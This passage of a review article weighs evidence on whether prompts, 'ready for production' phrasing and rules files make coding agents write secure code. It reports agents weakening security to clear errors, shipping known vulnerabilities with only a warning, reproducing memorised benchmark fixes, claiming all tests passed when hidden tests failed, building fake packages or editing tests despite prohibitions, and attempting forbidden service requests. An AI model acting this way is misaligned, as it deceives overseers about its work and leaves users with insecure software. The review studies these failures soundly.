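On the evaluation tasks, the tuned prompts cut vulnerabilities by up to 48%, while the share of programs passing their tests stayed about the same. On the 203 real-world tasks, which played no part in the tuning, the share of programs that were both secure and functional rose by up to 13.5%. The prompts helped with every kind of weakness except code injection and missing authentication. The team suggests that authentication requires design decisions that do not fit in one file.

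This is the strongest evidence here for Shift, but it is less convincing for Reliance. Even in the best case, reducing the share of vulnerable programs by 48% from 23% would still leave about 12% vulnerable on these tasks.

The tuned prompt beat two prompts that give little detail about any particular weakness, but the team did not test it against a page of advice from a security engineer, which might do nearly as well for less effort. The team also used Semgrep both to guide the tuning and to evaluate the result, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding the patterns that Semgrep recognises rather than the underlying weaknesses. Testing with a second scanner or a set of real attacks would help to distinguish between these.

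### Asking for a review and a repair

A follow-up request can get a model to use knowledge that it did not use while writing the code. Bruni and colleagues showed models their earlier code and asked them to find security problems, then asked in a second message for an improved version based on that criticism. Over repeated rounds, the three models repaired between 41.9% and 68.7% of the vulnerabilities. That is a substantial gain for two short messages, but even the best result left roughly a third unrepaired.

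Blain and Noiseux separately tested whether models could recognize vulnerabilities in code they had written. They returned 89 programs, each with a weakness proven by a solver, to the models that had written them, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable (78.7%). Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o caught 12 of 18. The models clearly had some relevant knowledge, but the test couldn't show whether they could tell vulnerable programs from safe ones because it included no safe programs. A model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

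In Flood's experiment, asking the model to review and fix its code produced the same average score as a prompt that didn't mention security. Bruni and colleagues requested the review in a separate message, so the model had to write specific criticisms before changing the code. That may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

Einstein and colleagues also scanned the programs with Semgrep. Whenever it flagged one, they gave the model the line number and asked for another version, up to 36 times. A few attempts with the tuned prompt left fewer tasks with findings than 30 attempts with any of the ordinary prompts. Some tasks were therefore still failing after 30 attempts, even though the model had been given the line number each time. If every attempt had an independent 23% chance of failure, fewer than one task in a thousand would still fail after five. The failures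 evidently cluster on particular tasks, where better information helps much more than extra attempts.

### Temperature and repeated runs

Flood calls temperature a security parameter and recommends higher settings for some models, but the evidence for this is weak. He ran 20 models at five temperatures from 0 to 1, and no model's best and worst scores differed by more than 3.1 points. One of five noisy scores will be the highest even if temperature has no effect.

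When Flood ran the same models five times at temperature 1, a model's scores varied by 6.65 points on average from noise alone. These repeats seem to use a different set of tasks, because the models scored much higher on them, so the two ranges are only roughly comparable. Scores on individual tasks were far less stable than the averages, and on 13.8% of tasks a model received full marks in one run and zero in another. In one example, a model's code for reading XML files only sometimes included the setting that stops a malicious file from pulling in other data.

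### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from reporting results in different units. Blain and Noiseux report a fall from 64.8% to 60.8%, which is four percentage points, or a relative cut of 6%. Einstein's and Bruni's teams report relative cuts of 48% and 56%, each the best result in its study rather than the average.

The starting rate matters too. Suppose an instruction widens the gap between the safe and unsafe scores by 1 at temperature 1, which divides the odds of vulnerable code by about 2.7. The same instruction then produces very different headlines:

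| Vulnerable before | Vulnerable after | Fall in points | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 3 | 62% |
| 65% | 41% | 24 | 38% |
| 95% | 87% | 8 | 8% |

Researchers who choose tasks on which a model nearly always fails should therefore expect a small effect, even from an instruction that would be useful on other tasks. Sampling at temperature 0, as Blain and Noiseux did, can completely hide a modest shift. Urmi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 but a top-p of 0.2, which usually leaves only the most likely token to choose from. The studies by Bruni, Ma and Einstein, which found larger effects, all sampled at temperature 1. This may be a coincidence, since they also used different tasks and prompts, but it would be easy to test.

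More specific wording seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. Ma's lists of risks and the tuned prompts produced large gains, and code examples had the highest average in Flood's table. But in Blain and Noiseux's test, mentioning integer overflow did not make memory allocation code safer. Naming a weakness may work only when the model has already learned a common, safe way to write the code. Parameterised queries are common in database tutorials, but Blain and Noiseux point out that public C code mostly lacks overflow checks.

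The choice of scanner can change the measured rate of vulnerable code more than any prompt does. On the same 250 programs, COBALT flagged 64.8% and Semgrep 6.4%. Neither figure is the true rate, since scanners miss weaknesses and raise false alarms, but the gap is 15 times as large as the effect of the security prompt. Each tool also detects improvement only in the weaknesses it looks for. A prompt that made every memory allocation safe would barely change Semgrep's count, and one that made every database query safe would not remove the overflows that COBALT finds.

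## Asking for secure code in whole applications and real projects

Developers who ask for a whole application usually list the features and leave most of the security requirements unstated. The model also has to write secure code in many places, rather than in a single function. In a web application, for example, looking up a user by email requires more than a parameterised query. The application also has to control who can look people up, how often they can try, and which details they get back. If other parts of the application access the user table, each of those needs protection too.

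### Requirements that nobody states

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examines how often this goes wrong in practice. A vibe-coded application is one that a user describes in ordinary language and a coding agent writes almost entirely. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source examples made with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions, and randomly sampled 200 web applications that were running on the public internet. AI auditors searched the code for flaws, and two of the researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand.

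They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the 200 applications had at least one. The researchers read the code, its history and its comments to work out how each vulnerability arose:

| How the vulnerability arose | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent missed a security rule that the request did not state | 658 | 55.5% |
| The agent chose an insecure design suited to a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
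| The agent added a protection in some places but not others | 110 | 9.3% |
| The agent fixed a visible error by weakening security | 100 | 8.4% |
| The agent left a security step to the user | 72 | 6.1% |
| The agent put off a task and never returned to it | 50 | 4.2% |
| The agent relied on an invented technical detail | 13 | 1.1% |
| The agent followed an insecure instruction | 9 | 0.8% |

The unstated rules in the first row include scrambling passwords before storing them and checking permissions on the server. An application that breaks these rules looks and behaves like one that follows them, so a user trying its features has no reason to complain.

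The problem in the third row can't occur in a single function. In one application, the agent wrote a check for a valid access key and applied it to a new group of routes (the addresses at which a web application accepts requests), but left eleven older routes open to anyone. The check was correct, so someone who reviewed only the new code would have seen nothing wrong. Larger applications have more places for such gaps. Applications with up to 5,000 lines of code had 2.1 vulnerabilities on average, and those with more than 20,000 lines had 12.4, although the larger applications had fewer per thousand lines.

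The 55.5% is less certain than it looks, because most of the original prompts no longer exist. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they could identify an insecure instruction only if it survived in the project's files or comments. The missing prompts also affect the first row. Some users may have asked for password scrambling in an unsaved prompt, and in those cases the agent ignored an instruction rather than missing an unstated rule.

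Software frameworks can supply some of the security requirements missing from a prompt. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two agents to build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and admin controls. Their prompts described the features but not the security settings, and they ran 33 attacks on the finished code. They attribute the main scores mostly to the framework. An instruction about which framework to use may therefore affect security even without mentioning it.

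### Whole backends

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of security reminders at this scale. In each of its 392 tasks, a model writes a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The team ran functional tests on each backend, along with attacks designed by security experts.

The team used three versions of the prompt. The first did not mention security, the second added a general reminder about security, and the third named the exact weaknesses that the attacks would target. Most developers could not give the model as much help as the third version does, because they would need to know the weaknesses in advance.

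The reminders involved a trade-off between security and correctness. A backend with more protections has more code that can fail, and the *BaxBench* summary concludes that security requirements make the programming harder and reduce correctness somewhat.

62% of the best model's backends were broken or vulnerable. On average across models, about half of the working backends were insecure. These results are from early 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared.

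### Adding a feature to an existing project

Most professional programming changes software that already exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark of such changes called SusVibes. It has 186 tasks from 100 open-source Python projects, with an average of 236,000 lines of code in each task's codebase. The team made each task from a real mistake:

1. They found a change in which developers had fixed a vulnerability and added a test for it.
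2. They went back to the version just before the fix.
3. One agent deleted the vulnerable feature, and another wrote a request to build it again. Its instructions told it not to mention security.
4. The project's older tests became the functional tests, and those added with the fix became the security tests.

Five software engineers reviewed the security tests and revised those that could reject a different but equally secure solution.

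In one task, the agent has to rebuild the part of a web library that restores a user's session, which keeps the user logged in between visits. The agent's code recorded how long a session should last but never compared that limit with the session's age. The code otherwise worked, but someone who stole a login cookie could still use it months later. The request didn't include an explicit requirement to reject old sessions, although a setting for their maximum age strongly suggests one.

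In the best-known result, Claude 4 Sonnet running in SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, produced working code on 57.0% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure on 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions therefore had the old vulnerability or a similar one. Gemini 3 Pro in the same program produced working code on only 37.1% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure on slightly more of them, 12.9%.

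As in the single-function studies, these tasks are harder than ordinary ones, because each involves a feature that a human developer had already got wrong. The feature requests did not mention security, but the surrounding prompt told the agent to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". The 11.8% is strong evidence against Reliance for that instruction on tasks like these. It provides no evidence about Shift, because the team did not run the agents without the instruction.

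Zhao and colleagues tested two stronger hints, each added to the general reminder, using Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. For the first, the agent received a list of security weaknesses and had to pick the most relevant ones before it began. For the second, the prompt named the weakness that the security tests would check.

| Guidance | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
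| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Reminder, and the agent picks likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Reminder, and the prompt names the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

The paper's abstract goes too far in saying that such hints "cannot mitigate these security issues". Naming the weakness raised the number of secure, working solutions from 22 to 28 and reduced the number of working solutions by only three. The paper's introduction reports a seven-point loss in function for both strategies, but this loss occurred only when the agent chose the weaknesses itself. However, the team ran each task once per strategy, and chance could produce differences of this size. The hints may have helped a little, but most of the security problem remained.

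The agent wasn't very good at guessing which weakness mattered. It picked about seven per task, although most tasks involved only one. Its picks covered 67% of the relevant weaknesses when its solution was secure and 56% when its solution worked but was insecure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent considering a list of risks may neglect functional requirements and edge cases. That would explain why functionality suffered more when the agent chose from the list than when it was told the relevant weakness.

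An agent that is given the correct name of a weakness still has to find where that weakness could arise in a large project and what the project already does about it. Of Claude 4 Sonnet's 22 secure solutions, 20 were on tasks where the reference solution changed only one file. One was on the 23 tasks with two changed files, and one was on the 33 tasks with more. Working code was also rarer on the multi-file tasks, so they may just be harder in every respect.

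### Newer agents and remembered fixes

Scores have risen since then. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, runs newer agents on an earlier version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. At the end of May 2026, the highest secure score on the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 in the agent program Cursor, compared with 7.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 in Cursor produced working code on 84.9% of the tasks, so about 72% of its working solutions still failed on security.

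The company has a commercial interest in low security scores, but it also had to correct scores that were too high. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the company found agents reproducing published fixes. The benchmark uses real vulnerabilities in public projects, so a model may have seen the repaired code in training. Some solutions contained long comments copied word for word from the official fix. Others gave the catalogue number of a vulnerability that the prompt never mentioned.

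Endor Labs removed credit for these solutions and also corrected how it counted the security tests. The table gives four of the results before and after, using the earlier GPT-5.5 scores that Endor Labs had published:

| Agent program and model | Works, before | Works, after | Secure, before | Secure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 61.5% | 62.6% | 20.1% | 22.4% |
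| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.9% | 75.4% | 24.7% | 20.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 73.7% | 23.5% | 14.5% |

In 137 of the 182 cases that the company classed as cheating, the agent recalled the fix from training. In a few others, it found a repaired copy of the library elsewhere in its workspace and copied from it. The prompt prohibited recovering an existing fix by any method, although it isn't clear that a model could follow this rule for a fix it had learned in training.

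The corrected figures are a better guide to how an agent will handle an unfamiliar project, because new code has no published fix to remember, though a remembered fix is just as useful to a developer. The figures still depend on a person or another model to judge whether a solution came from memory. In Endor Labs' test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the detector flagged seven solutions as possibly remembered, and the reviewing model classified all seven as reached independently.

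In a later round, Endor Labs ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first for both function and security. By then the company had stopped counting tasks that models tend to remember, so these scores can't be compared directly with those from June.

Changing the agent seems to have made more difference than adding a hint. GPT-5.5's secure score on the Endor leaderboard was about 16 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4's, while a hint naming the exact weakness added about 3 points in the SusVibes experiment. The two comparisons use slightly different tasks, and the first changes both the model and the program around it.

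### Seventy mistakes, replayed

After their audit, Deng and colleagues ran an experiment that compares instructions much more directly. They selected 70 of the vulnerabilities, covering every cause in their list except invented technical details, which were too hard to reproduce. For each one, they restored the project to its state before the mistake and asked an agent to rebuild the same feature. They checked by hand whether the same or a similar vulnerability reappeared.

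In the baseline condition, the agent used GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three models in its family, and received a short request like one a non-expert might write. Each of the seven other conditions changed one thing. All the prompts asked for the same feature, and none revealed the vulnerability. With three runs per condition, the experiment had 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs.

| Condition | Runs with the vulnerability (of 210) | Rate |
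|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Baseline plus "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Baseline plus "write well-structured code" | 48 | 22.9% |
| Baseline plus "review your changes" | 50 | 23.8% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |
| Added file of security guidance | 25 | 11.9% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |

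Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut the rate by more than half. It worked about as well as the security guidance, a file of written advice known as a skill. It also made as much difference as switching from the weakest model to the middle one. Switching from the middle model to the strongest brought no improvement.

These effects are probably too large to be noise. The three runs on one vulnerability are not fully independent, so the 210 runs carry less information than 210 independent ones would. But even if the three runs together gave no more information than one, the drop for "ready for production" would be about 2.3 times its standard error, and the rise for the detailed prompt about 2.5 times. The requests for well-structured code and for a review prevented only six and four failures out of 210, which could easily be chance. The paper's summary that nearly all the conditions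 helped is therefore generous, since three of the seven had a higher rate than the baseline and only two had a clearly lower one.

The phrase "ready for production" does not mention security, but it worked much better than asking for a review. One possible explanation is that an agent treats a short, casual request as a request for a demonstration, where shortcuts are reasonable, and the phrase rules out that interpretation. The phrase also reduced failures on the unstated rules from 16 of 66 runs to 4. It does not describe any of those rules, so the model must already have been able to follow many of them but did not do so in the baseline code.

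Asking for production-ready code doesn't always help. Blain and Noiseux's prompt also asked for it and made little difference, perhaps because their models were much older and had been trained on few safe versions of some of the C code.

### When more detail made it worse

The most surprising result in the experiment was that the rate of vulnerable code rose from 25.7% to 45.7% when the prompt was detailed and read as if it came from a professional. Deng and colleagues read the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of their work, and concluded that the technical instructions made the agents follow the request more literally and rely less on their own judgement about security.

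For the email lookup, a detailed request might specify the route, the database table, the fields to return and the error code for an unknown address, but omit a check on who is asking. An agent that builds exactly what this request describes will leave the lookup open to everyone. If the request is only to "let staff find a user by email", the agent has to design the route itself and may add a staff login.

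Wang and colleagues had found the opposite for single functions, where clear, detailed requests led to much safer access-control code than vague ones. The two results are compatible because Wang's clearest requests covered things like input validation and error handling, whereas Deng's team deliberately left the relevant protection out of every prompt. Detail seems to help when it includes the security requirement, but a prompt that looks complete without that requirement can do harm.

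Deng and colleagues advise users not to supply technical details that they don't fully understand. A developer who understands them could add the missing requirements or tell the agent that the list isn't exhaustive. The experiment didn't test either approach. Each condition changed only one thing, so the experiment also can't show whether adding "ready for production" to the detailed prompt would have improved the results.

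The results can also be split by the cause of the original vulnerability:

| Original cause | Baseline | "Ready for production" | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated rule | 16 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 24 of 66 |
| Design for a demonstration | 13 of 42 | 5 of 42 | 23 of 42 |
| Protection added in some places only | 4 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Fix that weakened security | 13 of 27 | 7 of 27 | 15 of 27 |
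| Task put off and forgotten | 6 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Insecure instruction | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Security step left to the user | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The detailed prompt did worse in every row, which makes it less likely that a few unusual projects caused the overall rise. Single rows are much weaker evidence, and the last two involve only four vulnerabilities each. For instance, the paper reports that "ready for production" raised the rate for insecure instructions from 8.3% to 25.0%, and suggests that the phrase may not override an explicit request for something unsafe. This is plausible, but the rise comes from only two additional failed runs. The baseline rate may also have been low by chance, since every other condition except the security guidance produced at least three failures in that row.

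### Three identical runs

The experiment included three identical runs for each of 560 combinations of a vulnerability and a condition. In 123 combinations (22.0%), the same request, in the same project and with the same model, produced both secure and insecure code across the three runs.

That is still much less disagreement than pure chance would produce. If every run had the same independent probability p of failure, three runs would disagree with probability

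1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

If every run had failed independently at the overall rate of 25.8%, 57% of combinations would have had a mix of passes and failures across their three runs. The observed share was 22%, which means that failures were concentrated in particular combinations. Each of the 123 mixed combinations accounted for one or two of the 434 failing runs, so between 63 and 103 combinations must have failed all three times.

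Generating the feature again can help when only some runs fail, but when every run fails, the request or the model probably has to change. None of the eight conditions prevented all 70 vulnerabilities, and half of the vulnerabilities recurred under at least three conditions.

### Noticing a risk and leaving it in

Deng and colleagues found that in 90 of the 434 failing runs (20.7%), the agent explicitly identified the risk and still delivered the vulnerable code, so better knowledge of security would not have prevented these failures. The agent often added a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem.

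The 20.7% excludes runs in which an agent noticed a risk and fixed it, because those runs succeeded, so it doesn't measure how often agents ignore risks they notice. To measure that, the researchers would also have to read the successful runs and count how often noticing a risk led to a fix. The figure could also be too low, because an agent may consider a risk without writing about it.

This gap may help explain why "review your changes" had so little effect. An agent that reviews its work, reports a problem in its closing message and stops has done what the request asked. Asking the agent to fix every problem it finds would be closer to the two-message procedure that worked better for Bruni and colleagues.

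A warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and the person responsible for a vibe-coded application may not be able to read the code. The audit found 50 vulnerabilities from tasks that an agent had put off and never finished, and 90% were of high or critical severity. In one application, the sign-in route looked up the user by email address, and password verification was left as a comment in the code to be added later. The application went online in that state, and anyone who entered a registered address was logged in.

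## Rules files, prohibitions and long sessions

Typing "ready for production" into every request is tedious and easy to forget. A coding agent receives a rules file at the start of each session, so users can write such instructions there once. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. Among these, the median project's instructions were 818 words long, and nearly all projects set at least one rule.

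### How the file reaches the model

The program around an agent's model, often called a harness, combines instructions from several people into one long text. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, distinguish six places where an instruction can appear:

- the harness's own default instructions
- the system prompt
- descriptions of tools, such as the one for running commands
- descriptions of skills, which are reusable guides to particular jobs
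- project files, including the rules file
- the user's request

The harness adds each file the agent opens and the output of each command to the prompt, then sends the longer prompt to the model again. The rules file stays in the prompt but makes up less and less of it. An 818-word file is roughly 1,100 tokens, so after the agent has read 100,000 tokens of source code and test results, the file is about 1% of the prompt. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) cites earlier research in which models often underused material in the middle of a long prompt. Some harnesses also compress a long conversation into a summary, which may lose the details of an instruction the user typed early on.

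Agents seem to follow instructions less well as a session goes on. McMillan found this decline, according to Ghimire and Damian (2026) in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*. The structure of the rules file made no difference in McMillan's study, so tidier headings probably won't prevent the decline.

Huang and colleagues tested whether an instruction's location affects its influence. They gave nine older models two contradictory rules in different places, then swapped the rules to separate the effect of location from any preference for one rule. Over 916 runs, the system prompt, the project's rules file and the user's request tied for the highest precedence, followed by tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. The user's request comes last in the text but only tied for first, so the latest instruction doesn't automatically take precedence. Moving a rule from the rules file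 to the system prompt may also make little difference. But the test used only four pairs of rules, and only six of the nine models individually showed this exact order.

### Followed, but without solving more tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026), a study led from ETH Zurich, tested whether rules files help agents finish their work. The team ran Claude Code, Codex (with two different models) and Qwen Code on 438 Python tasks. Of these, 300 came from well-known projects that had no rules file, and 138 came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted the tasks both without a rules file and with an agent-generated one. On the 138 tasks, it also worked with the developers' own file.

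| File | Change in success rate | p-value | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, well-known projects | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated, lesser-known projects | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by the developers | +2.4% | 0.21 | +19% |

Chance could easily explain all three changes in success, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). The cost increase was consistent across agents.

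The agents did act on the rules files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap must come from the projects themselves, since a project whose file mentions uv is usually set up for it. But on the same tasks, the agents also used project-specific tools more when they had a rules file. They ran more tests and read more files too, which helps explain the extra cost.

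Descriptions of the codebase were less useful. Eight of the 12 developers' files contained one, but agents with a rules file took at least as many steps to reach the files they needed to change as agents without one. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, searched for the rules file and reread it when the text was already in its prompt.

Khatri ran a smaller experiment with Claude Code and Codex on tasks from three real projects. The agents had no rules file, the full file in every prompt, or a set of reference pages they could open when needed. Claude Code succeeded in 24, 25 and 25 of 45 runs respectively, and Codex in 30, 29 and 27 of 51. These results don't rule out a useful effect, because Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time.

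The failures help explain why the files made so little difference. Khatri examined four tasks that an agent had narrowly failed and found that none of the failures was caused by a missing fact about the project. In one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a request failed. Four cases is a small sample, but a page of project conventions would be unlikely to prevent such a mistake.

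One file did seem to change how an agent worked. The AGENTS.md file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without any guidance, 2.44 times with the file and 1.67 times with the reference pages. It also finished about 24% sooner with either form of guidance. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Codex saved no time, so the effect may be due to chance. Still, the warning gives an agent information it can't easily get by reading the code.

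Both studies judged success by running tests, which usually can't detect whether the code follows a team's naming scheme or uses its preferred library. A rules file can therefore do what the team intended without raising the success rate.

### Rules that go against a model's habits

To measure compliance directly, Huang and colleagues gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with several user requests and 25 to 35 rules spread across the places where instructions can appear. The models followed between 72.1% (StepFun 3.5) and 85.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the rules that applied.

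Some of that compliance would have happened without the rules. To find out which rules oppose a model's default behaviour, the team withheld rules from nine models and recorded how the models behaved, using hand-assigned labels where this evidence was missing. Compliance with the rules that oppose the default ranged from 66.1% to 78.6%, and every model complied with them less often than with the rules overall.

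The average gap of 5.8 percentage points understates the difference because the overall rate includes the same rules. Those rules account for about 52% of the verdicts, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is about 5.8 / 0.48, or 12 points.

This is good evidence for Shift, since models would usually break these rules without the instruction. It is less encouraging for Reliance, because even the best model broke more than one in five of them. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey in which developers said they changed their rules mainly to correct an AI's errors, so the rules that teams add may mostly be of this harder kind.

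The exact rates are uncertain because a language model helped decide 86.8% of the verdicts. When the team tried another judge on a sample, the two judges agreed only 62.1% of the time. Where programs alone decided the verdicts, the gap between the overall rate and the rate for rules that oppose the default was larger, at 13.1 points.

### When a rule clashes with the task

Following a rule can also make the result worse. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, wrote a 278-word rules file for web applications that handle payments, insurance claims, schedules and access rights. He built 20 small repositories, each with a three-step programming task and hidden tests. Of the four agents, one worked on all 20 repositories and the other three were compared on 12. The agents worked with the rules file, with no file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable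 rules.

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Each figure is the average share of hidden tests passed after the last step. Three agents' scores barely changed. Claude Code did slightly worse with the neutral file than with the real rules, so differences of two or three points are probably noise. Codex lost almost a third of its score with the rules file and none with the neutral one, so the content of the rules caused the drop.

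Dhuri traced the loss to a rule about idempotency keys, which are labels that clients attach to requests so that the server can recognise a repeat and avoid, say, charging a card twice. The file required a key for any operation that a client might retry, and listed payment calls as an example. It also included an instruction to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex made the key mandatory on routes whose tasks hadn't mentioned it, and those routes then rejected requests without one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed.

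Codex's interpretation was defensible because the file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict, and he wrote the hidden tests according to his own, looser reading. The 67.7% score therefore reflects a disagreement about what the file meant more than poor programming. But a team with this file would get different behaviour from different agents, and clients that followed the original task description would receive errors.

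In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. In one case, Codex reported that all 17 tests passed, but the code passed only one of three hidden tests. The report was true of Codex's own tests, because it had written the new ones for the stricter behaviour. The 11 steps amount to only four separate decisions, because they come from four repositories in which Codex added the key in the first step and later steps inherited it. The first message in each repository mentioned the new requirement, so an attentive reader could have caught it.

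A more precise rule, such as "require an idempotency key on routes that charge a card", would have removed most of the ambiguity. Giving the reason for a rule might also help an agent judge where it applies, although Dhuri didn't test this. In Zarzycki's census, 74% of the instructions came without a reason.

The experiment couldn't show any benefit from the rules because no agent wrote a real bug of the kinds Dhuri looked for, even without the file. His checkers raised 31 warnings, and he judged them all to be false alarms without knowing which file the agent had received. The lack of bugs also prevented a useful test of whether the rules' influence faded over the three steps. Dhuri designed, ran and scored the study alone. He ran each combination of agent, repository and file only once, so it isn't clear how often Codex would make the same choice again.

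Rules can also conflict with existing code. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which others. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) when developers wrote them, and nearly all 33 stayed broken. An agent in such a project receives both the rule and examples of code that breaks it, but Ghimire and Damian didn't measure how agents respond to this. New violations were rare, occurring in 0.29% of commits with signs of an agent's help and 0.16% of others. The difference is based on only 14 violations and could be due to chance.

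### Telling an agent what not to do

Zarzycki estimates that 77.8% of projects with rules files prohibit something. In the Harness-IF tasks, models broke 20.8% of rules that forbid an action or cap a quantity, and 23.8% of rules that require an action or set a minimum. In ordinary work, therefore, prohibitions seem about as reliable as other rules. A much harder test is whether models obey a prohibition when they can appear successful only by breaking it.

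*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, describes such an experiment. Agents had to prepare small repositories so that each repository's tests would run, but each one needed a package that the agent couldn't obtain, for instance because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake version of the package or altered the tests. The correct response was to report that the setup was impossible.

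Matter first used the model Qwen3.5 Plus in SetupX, an existing agent for preparing repositories. Without a rule, all 16 runs ended in fabrication. He then added a rule to the prompt that the agent must not write a replacement for a missing package and must report the problem instead. Fabrication fell to 15 of 24 runs, a statistically significant improvement but still more than half.

The same rule had even less effect in CONTRIBUTING.md, a file of guidance for contributors that SetupX doesn't load automatically. With the rule in that file, 21 of 24 runs ended in fabrication, compared with all 24 when the file contained neutral text. Many agents never opened the file. When Matter had the harness show the file to agents at the first step, 9 of 12 runs still ended in fabrication.

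Forgetting can't explain all of this, because SetupX sent the prompt with the rule again at every step, and some agents mentioned the rule just before breaking it. In one run, the agent noted that it wasn't allowed to create a substitute, then called doing so "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". In another run, another agent wrote that it should report a failure, reconsidered, and built the fake package. Matter cautions that these passages may not show why the agents acted as they did.

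He then built a simpler agent and tested several remedies from research on reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the intended task. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in fabrication:

| Addition | Qwen3.5 Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
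| Policy that also prohibits fake packages | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that also prohibits fake packages, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Prohibition in the prompt, with an instruction to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| The same prompt, reporting tool, and automatic stop after a report | 0 | 0 |

Neither a general policy nor the reporting tool had an effect by itself. The combinations that worked for both models named the prohibited behaviour and told the agent what to do instead. With the prohibition in the prompt but no reporting tool, Qwen mostly avoided fabrication, but 13 of its 16 runs continued until they reached the 60-step limit. After Matter added the tool and the automatic stop, 15 of the 16 runs ended with a report of failure.

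Zero failures in 16 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17%, and these runs covered only two impossible repositories. The remedy also depended heavily on the harness. When Matter added the best combination to SetupX's existing interface, 7 of 16 runs still ended in fabrication. In Repo2Run, another agent of this kind, all 16 did. SetupX reached zero after he changed how the model issued commands. Repo2Run also needed a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests, and he removed a reminder about passing them that had followed every step. A prohibition may therefore fail because of pressure from other parts of the prompt, which the person who wrote the rule never sees.

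### Local conventions and firm boundaries

The best argument for a rules file is that it can state requirements that appear nowhere else. A model can't infer which package manager a team prefers or that its test suite takes 20 minutes, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally act on such instructions. The researchers recommend including only requirements that an agent can't already find in the repository, since each addition may make the agent slower and more expensive to run. If an agent occasionally breaks a convention, it usually does little harm because a reviewer can correct it.

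That tolerance is misplaced when a rule protects something a team must not lose. Dhuri gave three agents opportunities to overstep set limits, such as by using a service they had been told to avoid. For most of these tests, he placed a filter between the agent and a mock service to block forbidden requests regardless of the agent's instructions. Agents attempted such requests in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it, and the filter blocked them all.

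These numbers can't show whether the rules file made agents more careful. Because of an error in his script, Dhuri ran these tests only with the filter on, both for agents with the file and for those without one, so he couldn't measure how often either group would have overstepped with the filter off. He had also turned off the agents' own permission prompts, which might have stopped some attempts in normal use.

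A filter of this kind works only if someone can list the forbidden actions in advance. Some written rules can also become automatic checks. The ContextCov system, for example, compiles such checks from instruction files. Instructions such as "keep error messages friendly" or "don't refactor unrelated code" are hard to convert this way, so a team may have to rely on the rules file and a reviewer who knows the rules.

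## When code or a report only appears to comply

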